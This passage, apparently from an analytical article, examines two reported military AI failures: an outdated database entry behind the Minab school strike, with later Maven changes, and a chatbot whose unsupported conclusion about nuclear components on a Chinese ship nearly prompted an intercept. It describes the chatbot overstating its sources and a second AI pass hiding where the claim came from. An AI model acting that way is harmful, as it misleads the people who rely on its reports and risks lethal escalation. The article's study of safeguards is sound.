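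Many reports now give outdated intelligence as the cause, but they are not all independent. CBS News and The New York Times both cited people briefed on the same preliminary inquiry, and the mission noted that civil society organisations considered outdated intelligence the most likely explanation. Satellite images, which are separate evidence, show that the building once belonged to the base. This makes an outdated database entry plausible, but the images cannot show what the database contained.

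### Changes to Maven

Bloomberg reported in September that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target. It flags anomalies and inconsistencies, and helps analysts determine whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has added more open-source intelligence so that analysts can see civilian activity around a target more clearly. It has also strengthened the procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before commanders authorise strikes.

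These changes closely fit the Minab case. A program that compared the entry "IRGC site" with playground markings, a directory listing and the school's website could have flagged it on three grounds. But if outdated entries are as rare as launchers were in the province, and the program has the same error rates as that classifier, a list of 3,000 targets would produce about 176 flags, of which 27 would be correct. At an hour per flag, checking them would take 22 analysts one eight-hour day. That is little work before a planned campaign, but staff who find that some 85% of flags are false may start to dismiss them.

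Open-source information also requires care, because an enemy can add a fake school to an online map. The targeting experts cited by The Decoder propose using public map services to flag anomalies for a person to review. A listing would prompt someone to look at the building, but it would not count as proof or automatically protect the building.

Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. This limit keeps a model's mistakes out of data that other systems treat as fact, but it also means a person has to enter each correction. Until someone does, a planner using another tool gets the old entry, and a correct flag in Maven doesn't help that planner, just as the analyst's note didn't help in 2019.

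One solution would be to block a flagged target until a named person has corrected the database entry or confirmed it with a new date. The published accounts mention no such rule and give no figures on how many outdated entries the new checks have found. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that wrong intelligence could lead to further deadly mistakes.

### A chatbot's answer in a standard report

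The mistake about the Chinese ship began with a new inference rather than an old entry. CNN revealed the case on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), citing four anonymous people familiar with it. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, so no official has publicly confirmed or denied the account.

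In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) summarises the incident for the shipping news site gCaptain. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

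Forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and the other two said aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials called off the operation after they examined the underlying intelligence more closely and found the chatbot's mistake. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying.

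News outlets that retold the story disagree about who made the mistake and who found it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) blames the analyst for misidentifying the material, while Schuler blames the chatbot. Both may be at fault, since the chatbot produced the wrong answer and the analyst passed it on. Schuler says officials found the error, while The Jerusalem Post credits a Special Operations Command analyst. All three accounts rely on CNN, so any agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

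The chatbot worked from the intercepted signals, which were observations, and the manifest, which recorded what somebody had declared. The statement about nuclear components was a model-generated conclusion, and it remained one after the second use of AI changed its wording and layout.

CNN's account does not explain how the chatbot went wrong, but an invented example shows one possibility. Suppose the manifest lists vacuum pumps, which both food packers and uranium enrichment plants use. A search of public sources brings up articles about enrichment, and an intercepted call mentions an Iranian buyer. Language models often generate claims stronger than their sources support, and one could easily turn these pieces into "components for a nuclear weapons programme". If one in 1,000 such shipments goes to a weapons programme, and the call is 20 times as likely for those shipments as for ordinary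 ones, the probability that this shipment is bound for one is only about 2%.

The second use of AI may have done more damage than the first, because it removed the most obvious sign of where the claim had come from while adding no information about the cargo. If colleagues had been told that a chatbot had identified the cargo as nuclear components, they would probably have asked to see the manifest. A report in the usual format suggests that an analyst has already weighed the sources. Special Operations Command is not a member of the intelligence community, so the community's rule on disclosing the use of AI to recipients may not have applied.

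CNN also found that the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Different organisations use different systems and safety procedures, so an officer can't assume that another command checked its report the way the officer's own staff would have. The Pentagon's principles require AI systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, but they don't specify which document a watch officer should open before aircraft take off.

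The number of people who could write reports with AI is also growing. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to put leading models "directly in the hands" of three million civilian and military personnel, at every classification level. A single checking procedure might be too slow for routine supply questions or too lax for boarding a foreign ship. A common standard could instead require each report to state whether a model produced any of its claims, which original sources a person opened, and when. Each organisation could then decide how much checking its tasks require.

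### Which safeguards would have caught each error?

The two mistakes would have escaped different checks:

| Safeguard | Minab | The Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI produced the claim | No, if the error came from the old database entry | Probably, if readers had acted on it |
| Date when someone last checked the claim | Probably, because the building's use had changed years earlier | No, because the conclusion was new |
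| Software that compares a claim with its cited source | No, because the database did list an IRGC site | Probably, if the manifest and intercepts did not support the claim |
| Evidence from an independent source | Yes, such as the school's website | Possibly, such as port records or photographs of the loading |
| A person opening the original material | Yes, if the correction had also reached the planners | Yes, and this reportedly stopped the operation |

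Relying on only one of these safeguards could have made the other mistake more likely. Staff who mainly check items marked as AI-generated may accept an unmarked database entry because it looks like established fact. A report about the ship dated only hours or days earlier would have reassured staff who look mainly for old dates.

Public web pages could have saved the school, while in the ship case a chatbot mixed public information into a false conclusion. Much of the difference came from the form in which people received the information. An analyst can examine and question a playground in a satellite image or a listing in a directory. When a chatbot has combined public pages with intercepts in one sentence, the analyst has to work out which parts came from which source before checking any of them.

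A confidence score would have helped little at Minab unless it covered the building's current use. A model could be 99% certain, and correct, that the coordinates matched the database entry even if the entry was out of date. A low score might have prompted a check of the report on the ship, but only if the second use of AI had kept the score in the finished version.

Officials had a chance to correct the mistake about the ship because aircraft can turn back and a boarding party can wait. If the boarding had gone ahead, the Americans would eventually have seen the cargo, though perhaps only after a confrontation with China. At Minab, nobody was going to see inside the building before the missiles hit it, so the check had to come earlier. There were years to make it, because the building was fixed and on a prepared list.

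Checking the ship's cargo would have been more urgent, since a ship can reach port and unload. But a cargo vessel travelling at 14 knots covers only about 26 kilometres in an hour. Unless the ship was already close to a port or to waters where the Americans could not follow, an analyst could have spent an hour reading the manifest before anyone ordered the aircraft to take off.
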